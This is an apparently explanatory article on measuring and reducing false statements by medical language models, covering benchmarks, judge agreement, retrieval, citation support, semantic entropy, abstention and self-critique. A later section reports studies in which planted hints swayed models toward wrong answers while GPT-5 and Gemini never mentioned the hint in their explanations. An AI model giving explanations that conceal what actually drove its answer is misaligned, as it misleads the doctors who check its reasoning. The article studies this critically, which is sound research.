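Other researchers check whether medical evidence supports what a model writes. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter, reports on a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. Evidence supported 60% to 65% of the output, and the "conservative" hallucination rate was 34% to 37%.

The two ranges add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that the study counted nearly everything without support as a hallucination. That standard is strict because a true statement fails it if the checker can't find the right paper, so the rate depends partly on how well the checker searches. The rates for GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 are also surprisingly close, within five percentage points, though the models were released almost three years apart. GPT-5 may be no better at staying within the evidence, or the method may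 miss whatever improved. Ashoo doesn't give the unit, the reference or the judge, so readers can't tell whether a rate of 34% is better or worse than Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%.

### Weighting errors by harm

None of these rates distinguishes a wrong drug dose from a wrong date of birth unless researchers grade the errors by severity. Grading produces a harm-weighted score, but the score depends on how much weight severe errors get, and reasonable doctors could defend different weights. Suppose model A makes ten minor errors, and model B makes two minor errors and one severe one. If a severe error counts as much as five minor ones, A scores 10 and B scores 7, so B looks safer. If it counts as much as ten, B scores 12, so A looks safer.

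OpenAI's HealthBench, a well-known benchmark, scores responses to healthcare conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the response follows instructions. Each criterion is weighted by a number of points, and a response can lose points for harmful content. The score is the share of the maximum points that a response earns, so a score of 67% does not mean that a third of the statements are false.

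A point total can also hide a fatal omission. For example, a conversation about chest pain might be graded on four criteria worth 10, 8, 7 and 5 points, with the 10 points given for telling the patient to seek emergency care. A response that meets every criterion except that one scores 20 out of 30, or 67%. A response that says only "go to an emergency department now" scores 33%, though it is much better for a patient with a clot in the lung.

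Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose capping a response's score at a fixed limit if it misses a safety-critical item, however well it does elsewhere. In an experiment they cite, Ismail and colleagues wrote five deliberately difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. The models they tested met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the most critical ones. An average over all criteria can therefore look good when a response misses the most important ones, though five hard scenarios can't show how often this happens in practice.

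HealthBench is also limited for decision support because it tests responses in conversations, while a doctor may want a model to read years of letters and results. Jiang and colleagues found no instrument that tests whether a model recognises that a later document replaces an earlier one, as when a biopsy report overturns a provisional diagnosis.

The NOHARM benchmark measures harm more directly. It uses real questions that primary-care doctors sent to specialists, and experts rated each option for managing a case by how much it would help or harm the patient. A model can score badly by recommending something harmful or by failing to recommend something necessary. Because a doctor had already picked out the relevant facts and framed the question, NOHARM doesn't test whether a model would overlook a knee replacement in a record of several hundred pages.

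Some harm scores do not measure correctness. The score in *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) rises with each phrase that could lead to harm if a patient acted on it, such as an instruction to change a dose, a mention of a high-risk drug or advice to seek urgent care. Doshi sets the weights by hand and divides the total by a term that grows slowly with the length of the response. The method takes little work because nobody has to check whether the medical content is correct. But "go to hospital now, you may need a blood thinner" would score as risky even when it is right, while "it is probably a strained muscle" might contain no risky phrase even if the diagnosis is wrong. Doshi presents the score as a way to compare how models behave, not as a way to detect hallucinations, and it should not be used for that purpose.

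### How reliable the judges are

Physicians usually decide what counts as an error, but they often disagree. In the earlier version of their paper, Kim and colleagues had seven medically trained annotators label responses to 20 published hospital cases. One annotator objected that a timeline written by GPT-4o left out the patient's gastric bypass, another that it ignored the timing of two earlier visits, and a third that it put some examination findings at the wrong point. All three objections may be fair, but they would produce different error counts. The first is also an omission, which many studies would not count as a hallucination. Agreement on the type of hallucination averaged 0.27, on a scale from 0 (no overlap between labels) to 1 (identical labels).

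Grading by physicians is also slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a second language model instead. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested this on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an AI assistant. Physicians considered 357 of the assistant's responses incorrect, which included incomplete answers and failures to send a patient for urgent help. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the physicians' rules, worked examples and approved clinical guidance. Its ratings of whether a response was correct matched the physicians' in 93.4% of cases.

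Raw agreement flatters a judge when most answers are correct. If 98% of responses are correct, a judge that approves everything will agree with the physicians 98% of the time without catching a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The physicians approved 928 responses and the judge approved 913, so two graders who approved responses at random at those rates would agree about 59.4% of the time. Kappa is then (0.934 − 0.594) ÷ (1 − 0.594), or about 0.84, compared with zero for the judge that approves everything.

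A kappa of 0.84 is high, and other model judges may not match it. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit by Norman and colleagues of 21 judges and roughly half a million judgements, in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. The audit also found that a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be strongly biased by the order of the responses. Raw agreement with experts and self-consistency are therefore not enough to show that a judge is reliable.

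The Mayo judge and the assistant it graded both run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be a weakness, because Collaco and colleagues list a preference for a model's own output among the known biases of such judges. The judge rejected 50 responses that the physicians had approved and approved 35 that they had rejected, so it was not lenient overall. It could still miss the same errors as the assistant, and these would be among the 35 responses that only the judge approved.

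The two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, so the judge's estimate of the assistant's accuracy (71.1%) was very close to the physicians' (72.2%). They would not cancel out if the assistant rarely made errors. Suppose a judge with the same error rates checked 10,000 note sentences, of which 147 contained hallucinations, as in Asgari and colleagues' study. It would catch about 133 of them and wrongly flag about 531 correct sentences. The reported hallucination rate would be 6.6% instead of 1.47%, and four out of five flags would be false alarms. The judge would still be useful for choosing which sentences physicians should read. They would check about 664 sentences instead of 10,000 and miss about 14 of the 147 hallucinations.

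## Reducing false statements before the clinician sees them

Developers can give a model reliable text to answer from, withhold an answer when the model seems unsure, or have that model or another check a draft. More authors have recommended these remedies than have tested them. Of the 21 sources that Heydari and Alavi reviewed, 16 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces, and only five reported experiments or model evaluations.

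### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation means giving the model passages from guidelines, papers or the patient's record and asking it to answer from them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual setup. Software splits the source texts into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor asks a question, the software converts the question the same way and fetches the chunks with the most similar numbers. The model receives these chunks along with the question and writes an answer, usually with citations. A hospital can update such a tool by replacing an old guideline, without retraining the model.

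Retrieval can help a great deal on a narrow subject. Heydari and Alavi describe a urology system that Sriram and colleagues tested on 150 questions in 2025. It gave better answers than the baseline model in 88.5% of cases, and an 8-billion-parameter model with retrieval outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model without it. The system also declined to explain "Aadhises", a disease that does not exist. A tool that covers all of medicine has far more text to search, and so more chances to fetch the wrong passage.

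In the case of the woman with chest pain, a search for passages similar to "chest pain" would probably return cardiology letters and old heart tracings, but could easily miss the letter about her knee replacement. The model might then summarise every fetched passage accurately and still omit the fact that mattered most. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had an LLM choose relevant guideline sections from short summaries. It returned fewer sections than either word matching or numerical similarity, and included the right one more often. This may work less well on a patient's record, which can be hundreds of loosely ordered documents without a guideline's chapters and headings.

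A model can also draw a wrong conclusion from the right passage. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) asked the medical model BioMistral-7B whether a patient's haemoglobin had improved between two dates. Its answer was that the level had not improved from 9.0 to 11.6. Both numbers were correct, so a better search would not have prevented the wrong conclusion.

Some models rely too heavily on the text they retrieve. Heydari and Alavi summarise a 2024 study of models that interpret medical images, in which Xia and colleagues' retrieval system cut over-reliance from 43.31% to 8.38%. Over-reliance here means the model's reliance on retrieved text, not a doctor's reliance on the model.

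### Whether citations support the claims

A citation can fail even when the search and the answer are both good. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A link often shows only that the source exists.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources cited by seven LLMs supported their answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

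In their preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 split each response into statements and compared every statement with every page that the response cited. A statement passed if any of those pages supported it, even if the model had cited that page for something else. A doctor who opened only the link beside a statement would therefore have found support less often. GPT-4's classifications matched the consensus of three doctors in 88% of 284 statement-source pairs.

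Part of the reason may be how models produce citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a retrieval-augmented model and found that adding a citation and drawing the statement from the cited text are separable steps. A model can therefore write a claim from memory and cite a passage on the same topic.

Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter format that required the model to follow each claim with a word-for-word quote from the guideline. A doctor can then check the claim without opening another document. They gave 14 LLMs the same retrieved sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions that another model had written from those guidelines. Software checked whether each quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting.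 A judge model was then given only the question, the claim and its quotes, and assessed whether the quotes supported every part of the claim.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims that the quote fully supports | Claims with full support in the quote or elsewhere in the fetched sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
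| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 invented no quotes in 1,065 citations, but its quotes fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. The other claims could still be true. In one example, it wrote that a woman should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. A doctor who sees most of a sentence confirmed may well assume the quote covers the rest.

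Claude Opus 5 made 347 claims that added something the quote did not cover, but the judge found evidence for 316 of these elsewhere in the sections the model had received. That left about 31 claims, or 5% of the total, with a detail that might have had no basis in the guidelines. Another 40 claims overstated the strength of a recommendation, and nine applied one to too broad a group of patients. These errors were less common than the additions, but they could matter more than a missing date because they change which patients a doctor treats and how firmly she advises them.

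GPT-5-mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, so the results depend partly on how a model chooses its quotes, not only on its overall ability. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences, which are harder to support in full, but it trailed GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues told the models explicitly that the quotes must support every point, most of them improved, but a gap remained.

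The judge's verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators on 70 claims (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81), but both annotators had co-written the paper. The test was also close to a best case, because the guidelines contained the answer to every question. It involved no patient records. It also did not measure correctness, and a quote from an outdated guideline can fully support advice that is now wrong.

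### Semantic entropy

Retrieval does not show when a model is guessing. A guess often changes when someone repeats the question, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Farquhar and colleagues used this variation to develop a measure called semantic entropy, published in *Nature* in 2024. A 2024 post from their Oxford research group, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, notes that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, though the causes may differ. Semantic entropy targets errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

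The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A separate language model then groups the answers by meaning and puts two answers together if each implies the other. "Pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in the lung" therefore count as one answer. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, p is the share of the answers that fall into a group, and the entropy is

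H = −Σ p log p

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the groups.

If a model answers ten times about the woman's chest pain, it might name a strained muscle six times, a pulmonary embolism three times and an inflamed heart lining once. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Semantic entropy, measured here in nats, is 0 when ten sampled answers all have the same meaning and about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, when each has a different meaning. The developer chooses a cutoff, and the tool flags or withholds answers whose entropy is above it.

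The measure shows that the model is inconsistent, but not which answer is right. Here, the right answer, embolism, was in the minority. A score of 0 does not mean that the answer is correct, either. If the nurse's "muscular?" leads the model to diagnose a strain every time, all ten answers will be the same and wrong. Farquhar acknowledged this in a press release from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

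High entropy can also be a false alarm. A question such as "what could cause this pain?" has several good answers, and a model may give a different one each time without being wrong. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* describes a method by Hou and colleagues that rewords the question to separate uncertainty caused by unclear wording from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. Long answers take more computation to check. A six-line summary contains many claims, and the software has to test each one separately, because the model may give the same blood pressure every time but different findings from the patient's scan.

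*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines the entropy of ten sampled answers with the output of a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. The classifier could catch some errors that the model makes consistently, if they resemble errors in the classifier's training data.

Researchers have begun to adapt semantic entropy to medicine. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) cites a study by Penny-Dimri and colleagues that applied semantic entropy to women's health. *VIHD* (2026) applies it to questions about medical images by sampling one set of answers normally and another with parts of the image's encoding masked.

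*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tests a signal that takes less computation, the probability that the model assigns to its answer, on medical licensing exams in several languages. It measures success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. Entropy calculated from the same probabilities did equally well, but this was not semantic entropy, because the answers were not grouped by meaning. Exam answers are usually chosen from a list, so these figures may not apply to a paragraph of clinical advice.

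### Abstention

Abstention means that the model gives no answer when its confidence is too low. Developers can encourage this during training and testing with a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, or impose it afterwards using any confidence signal. Abstention also withholds some answers that would have been right.

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 questions, using GPT-4o's AUC of 0.87. The calculation assumes that the model answers 900 correctly, which is close to GPT-4o's accuracy on American licensing questions, and that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width.

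| Cutoff | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Low | 45 | 48 | 907 | 52 (5.7%) |
| Medium | 180 | 77 | 743 | 23 (3.1%) |
| High | 450 | 94 | 456 | 6 (1.3%) |

The low cutoff removes nearly half of the wrong answers and withholds about one right answer for each wrong one removed. Raising the cutoff further withholds many more right answers per error removed. Moving from the medium cutoff to the high one removes another 17 wrong answers but withholds 270 more right ones, or about 16 for each error. At the extreme, MediPhi accepted no false claims in the Mount Sinai study because it refused almost every question.

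The right cutoff depends on the task. A high cutoff is only a minor inconvenience to a doctor checking a common dose, because she can look it up elsewhere if the tool declines to answer. But a doctor with a puzzling patient may prefer an uncertain suggestion to none.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* also points out that a retrieval tool limited to approved sources can refuse more safely when those sources contain no evidence. Declining is harder in summaries, because a model that drops every doubtful line turns a possible hallucination into a content omission. If the tool was unsure about the knee replacement and left it out, the doctor would be no better off, so the tool would have to show that it had withheld something.

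### Self-critique and corrected errors

A tool can also try to repair a doubtful answer instead of withholding it. Liao and colleagues tested this on real hospital records, whereas the citation studies used guidelines and web pages. They used 962 questions about discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database, covering details such as the final diagnosis or the drugs prescribed at discharge.

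They first collected 348 incorrect answers from BioMistral-7B, together with the correct ones. The repair process then has these steps:

1. The model answers the question from the discharge summary.
2. It reviews its answer and names the most significant error. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. If it finds an error, the software retrieves an example from the collection, choosing the one with the most similar discharge summary.
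4. The model writes a new answer, using the example and its own description of the error.
5. It compares the two answers and keeps the original if the new one has more errors.

Accuracy rose in all five models, and the rise was statistically significant in three. DeepSeek-R1-8B gained the most, from 76.9% to 85.9%, which removed about 39% of its errors. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 92.1% to 94.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 91.6% to 92.8%. The strongest model, Qwen3-8B, had little room to improve and rose from 96.3% to 98.0%. The weakest, BioMistral, could not reliably criticise its own answers, and its small gain could have been due to chance. Self-critique therefore seems to work best in models that make a fair number of errors but are capable enough to detect them. All five models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to the large models behind commercial products.

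When Liao and colleagues put examples of correct answers, corrected errors or both into the prompt without the self-critique steps, accuracy barely changed and sometimes fell. Asking the models to reason step by step helped some but not others.

The size of the gains is uncertain. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Liao and colleagues adjusted its results for its own mistakes, which they estimated from 100 answers that medical students had labelled. GPT-4o accepted 83 of the 87 correct answers (95.4%) and 2 of the 13 wrong ones (15.4%), so the adjustment was

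true accuracy = (observed accuracy − 0.154) ÷ (0.954 − 0.154)

Dividing by 0.8 makes every gain a quarter larger, so DeepSeek's observed gain was about 7.2 percentage points, not 9.0. The 15.4% is also a rough estimate, because it is based on only 13 wrong answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%. According to the paper, GPT-4o had accepted 63 of the 100 answers and rejected 37, but the table used for the adjustment has 85 accepted and 15 rejected. These problems don't turn any gain into a loss, but the reported results are also the best that the method achieved for each model, which probably makes it look more effective than it is.

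A repair step seems most needed when a patient has several discharge summaries. Before repair, BioMistral answered 74.1% of questions correctly when the patient had one summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. Its limit of about 4,000 tokens probably explains part of the decline, since long summaries may not have fit. Newer models can process far more text, but Liao and colleagues expect long records to remain difficult because they mix dense terminology with events from different times.

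### Checking by a second model

Some developers use a different model to check an answer, because the model that wrote it may repeat a misreading of the record when it reviews its own work. The second model compares each claim with the source and flags those without support. Flagging individual claims shows the doctor which parts of a long answer to distrust, which a single overall rating would not do.

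Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, used a panel of five LLMs to check facts from summaries of cancer research. The models voted separately, without seeing one another's reasons. The panel agreed best with human experts (kappa 0.67) when at least four of the five models had to accept a fact. Agreement was lower among the experts themselves (0.43) and among the models (0.40). Low agreement among the models can be useful, because a vote can correct mistakes only if the models make different ones.

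The panel judged 9.6% of the facts in model-written summaries to be hallucinations, compared with 40.6% in plain-language summaries written by people. Stenzl and colleagues suggest that the human writers had added background for lay readers that was missing from the original abstract. Such a filter flags statements the source does not support, including some that are true. In a clinic, it might flag a correct explanation of a drug's side effects because the patient's record does not mention them.

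The study used models from 2024 and published abstracts instead of patient records. All five judges were among the ten models that wrote the summaries, and several authors work for Pfizer or Digital Science, a research software company. Liao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Chung and colleagues checked model-written patient documents against electronic health records, a test closer to what a hospital needs.

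A second model helps less when the models share errors. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 false statements and each checker misses 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, two checkers will both miss about four, and three will all miss about one. But if 15 of the false statements rest on a misconception that every model shares, two or three checkers will still miss about 15. Adding checkers would also produce more false alarms if any one of them could flag a statement. Three checkers that each wrongly flag 5% of correct statements would together flag about 14% of them if their false alarms are unrelated.

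*MedHallu* (2025) offers indirect evidence that some errors are hard for any checker to catch. For each medical question, a model generated 50 false answers, and software grouped them by meaning. Answers in the same group tended to either all fool the LLM detectors or all be caught, so rewording a false claim made little difference. The groups that fooled the detectors were closer in meaning to the correct answer. A summary with the right drug but a slightly wrong dose may therefore be harder to catch than one that names an unrelated drug.

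Different models also read the same record, so a panel would not catch a false diagnosis that came from another patient's misfiled letter.

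## Whether a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer

Some false statements will pass every check and reach the doctor, usually with an explanation attached. The kind of explanation is the first thing that determines how much the doctor can learn from it about where the answer came from.

### Four things offered as explanations

A feature score gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. In a tool that predicts sepsis, for example, the scores might attribute most of a patient's risk to her lactate level. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, vary the inputs, record how the output changes, and fit a simple approximation of the model's behaviour around that one patient. A heat map colours the regions of an image that most affected the result. Feature scores and heat maps could both reveal that a model relied on something irrelevant, such as a label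 in the corner of an X-ray. But a doctor can't tell from a bright patch over the left lung whether the model responded to fluid, a rib or the edge of the heart.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. If the steps come first, the model uses them as input when it writes the answer, so they can affect what it writes. The chain could therefore reveal the error behind a wrong answer, such as a misread date, although it may leave out other influences.

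A rationale written after the answer cannot have affected it, and can at best correctly reconstruct what did. Doctors often can't tell whether they are reading a rationale or a chain of thought, because many commercial models reason in hidden text and display only a short account. The three reasons given for a strained muscle in the chest-pain example could be either.

Cited sources show a doctor where to check a claim, but they don't show why the model made it, because a model can cite a source for a claim it generated from its training.

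### The 2021 argument against post-hoc explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) gave the best-known warning about explanations of medical AI, before ChatGPT was released. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argued that, for decisions about individual patients, the methods of the time were unlikely to make health workers trust AI, show how it reached its decisions or reduce bias. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's answer but not what it detected there, and the doctor assumes that it detected what she would have. They recommended thorough validation, in the developer's own hospital and elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explanations.

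Babic and colleagues made a similar case that year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. The usual methods produce an explanation only after an opaque model has made the decision. The researchers called the result "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

Later evidence on imaging supports the warning. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study in which heat maps performed worse than human clinicians. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, found that explanations were still unstable and often a poor match for the model's actual logic.

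Critics of the 2021 argument can accept all this and still object to its remedy, because validation only measures average performance. If a tool is right about 95% of patients, the doctor still doesn't know whether a particular patient is among the other 5%, and a good explanation might help her tell. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) concedes that current methods are unsatisfactory, but argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial so they can evaluate the conclusion. It adds that explanations help doctors and patients exchange information, and affect how doctors behave when they might be liable.

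McCradden, an AI ethics researcher, calls it "problematic" to require an explanation for each prediction, given the current state of the field, in the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024). She and Stedman, a lawyer, argue that a good decision must advance the goals of care and be legally defensible, and that doctors must weigh many other factors even when a tool is accurate.

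Another option is to use models that people can read directly. A risk score that adds points for age, pulse and recent surgery needs no separate explanation, because its rules show how it reached the total. Such scores work for some predictions, but they cannot summarise a record or answer an open question.

A fluent explanation from an LLM doesn't prove how the model reached its answer, because the same model writes both. LLMs seem to provide what heat maps lacked, because their explanations are in the doctor's own language, but researchers still have to test those explanations by changing the input and seeing how the output changes.

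### Removing findings and planting hints

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to give an answer and up to five reasoning steps, quoting the words from the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one step's quoted words at a time and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they counted that step as causal.

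Only 10% to 12% of the steps passed this test, depending on the model. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often justify answers they reached in some other way. They also report that removing steps "improved predictions more often than it harmed them", which would be odd if the models relied on those steps to reach their answers.

The second claim does not follow from their figures. GPT-5 initially answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Removing a step turned a right answer wrong in about 5% of cases, and a wrong answer right in about 31%. Because the 5% applies to 92 questions and the 31% to only 8, GPT-5 lost about 4.6 right answers per 100 questions and gained about 2.5. That fits the drop in its accuracy from 92% to 90%. The same calculation gives about 9.5 lost and 2.0 gained for Claude, and 8.0 lost and 2.4 gained for Gemini. Removing information lowered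 accuracy overall, as one would expect if the models were using it.

The 10% is also hard to interpret, as one of the paper's examples shows. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells with large microbe-filled vacuoles. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. Blanking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves in a sentence saying that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. The model still has the same information, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether it used the infections.

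The hint test is more convincing. The researchers added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. GPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while GPT-5's and Gemini's never did.

The researchers added the hint themselves, so they know what changed the answer. If a model switches to option B when the hint is added but gives only medical reasons for B, its explanation leaves out the main cause. The software detected acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtle ones, but a result of zero out of 100 for two models is hard to attribute to a crude search.

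Claude followed the wrong hint about as often when its explanation mentioned the hint (80.4%) as when it did not (79.6%), so more open explanations did not come with better answers. An open explanation would still help a doctor, who could see that the diagnosis came from someone's suggestion and discount it. In the chest-pain case, such an explanation would mention the nurse's "muscular?". A real note like this is a much weaker hint than a line that claims to give the correct answer, so the 74% to 85% range does not estimate how often a model would follow such a note.

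A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always option B, then asked one with a different correct option. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that this kind of cue could cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, without the models mentioning it in their explanations. Newer models may resist the cue better, or these medical questions may have been too easy for it to matter.

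### The Causal Faithfulness Score

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned the removal test into a score. They gave six models 150 exam questions from the same source and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed each concept's mention from the question and asked again. The Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) is

CFS = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

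The worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question is what further tests would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, in which a piece of chromosome 22 is missing. It cited five concepts: the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland.

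Removing either the facial features or the mother's substance use did not change the model's answer. Removing the heart defect changed the answer to a sign of a blocked bowel. Bolla and colleagues report that removing either of the last two concepts also changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60.

Those last two results are puzzling because the model inferred DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid, and neither is listed among the baby's findings in the case as printed. If there was nothing to remove, the model gave a different answer to the same question. That is plausible, since GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer to this question after one of three rewordings that kept the clinical details. Of the three concepts that do appear in the case, only removing the heart defect changed the answer.

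The mean score across all six models was 0.233, or just over one concept in five, although the paper's separate averages for right and wrong answers imply about 0.25. Right answers scored lower (0.212) than wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues call this the "correctness paradox" and suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts, then add plausible clinical reasons.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the score counts every changed answer as an effect of the removal, even though models sometimes change their answers anyway. Elsewhere in the paper, Bolla and colleagues measured these other changes by asking each question ten times with nothing removed.

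| Model | Repeat runs that departed from the usual answer | Removals that changed the answer (CFS) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

OpenBioLLM changed its answer about as often when nothing was removed as when something was. Its score may therefore be almost entirely noise, if the removal runs used the same amount of randomness. MedGemma's score is much less likely to be noise, because the model rarely changed its answer when a question was repeated. Models are probably least stable on the questions they get wrong, which would raise the score for wrong answers without making the explanations more faithful. Random answer changes would also help explain why the score fell as answers became more consistent, which Bolla and colleagues present as a warning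 against trusting consistent models. A fairer estimate would subtract the changes that occur when each question is repeated with nothing removed.

They also warn against relying on agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. However, the same model shared only 3% to 13% of its concepts between runs, even though the general wording of its reasoning was fairly stable. The comparison may well count "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" as different concepts, in which case two models could have the same reasons and still score near zero.

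### When one finding is enough

More fundamentally, both removal tests show whether the model needed a finding, which is different from whether it used it. Suppose a model diagnoses pulmonary embolism whenever at least four of five findings are present, and a patient has all five. All five count equally towards the diagnosis, so an explanation that lists them is faithful. But removing any one leaves four, so the diagnosis stands and the CFS is 0.

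The next table compares this model with three others. Each cites the same five findings.

| What produces the diagnosis | CFS | Answer after removing all five findings | Is the explanation faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five findings together | 1.00 | Changes | Yes |
| Any four of the five | 0.00 | Changes | Yes |
| Recent surgery plus any two of the other four | 0.20 | Changes | Yes |
| A colleague's note that reads "PE?" | 0.00 | Stays the same | No |

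A faithful explanation can score 1, 0.2 or 0 here, and an unfaithful one can also score 0. The published mean of 0.233 is close to the third model's score, so the explanations could be mostly faithful, but they could equally well be mostly unfaithful.

Redundancy could also explain why right answers scored lower. A typical case has several clues that point the same way, so models tend to get it right and losing one clue rarely changes the answer. In a hard case, the answer may depend on a single result. Bolla and colleagues found higher scores on harder questions. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, although only 23 questions counted as hard. Bolla and colleagues interpret the low scores on easy questions as a sign of shortcuts, but redundancy would produce the same pattern.

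Researchers could separate the two by removing findings in combination. Five findings have 32 combinations of present and absent, compared with the six that a one-at-a-time test covers, so this method is slower but feasible. SHAP already uses this idea, averaging a finding's effect over the combinations of other findings. For the second model in the table, SHAP would credit each finding with a fifth of the diagnosis instead of zero.

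Removing all the findings at once makes the case so unusual that the model may give almost any answer. It therefore helps to remove the suspected hidden cause as well. If the model still gives the same diagnosis without the five findings but not without the colleague's note, the diagnosis depended on the note.

Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses interactions between steps, and they call their 10% figure a lower bound. But random changes in the answer raise the figure, so it may not be a lower bound. Jiang and colleagues also make the redundancy objection, and add that a changed answer does not by itself show that the explanation was faithful. Their October 2026 review found only one clinical test of this kind, the Afolabi study. Neither that study nor the Bolla study used real patient records or free-text answers.

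### The dispute over chain of thought

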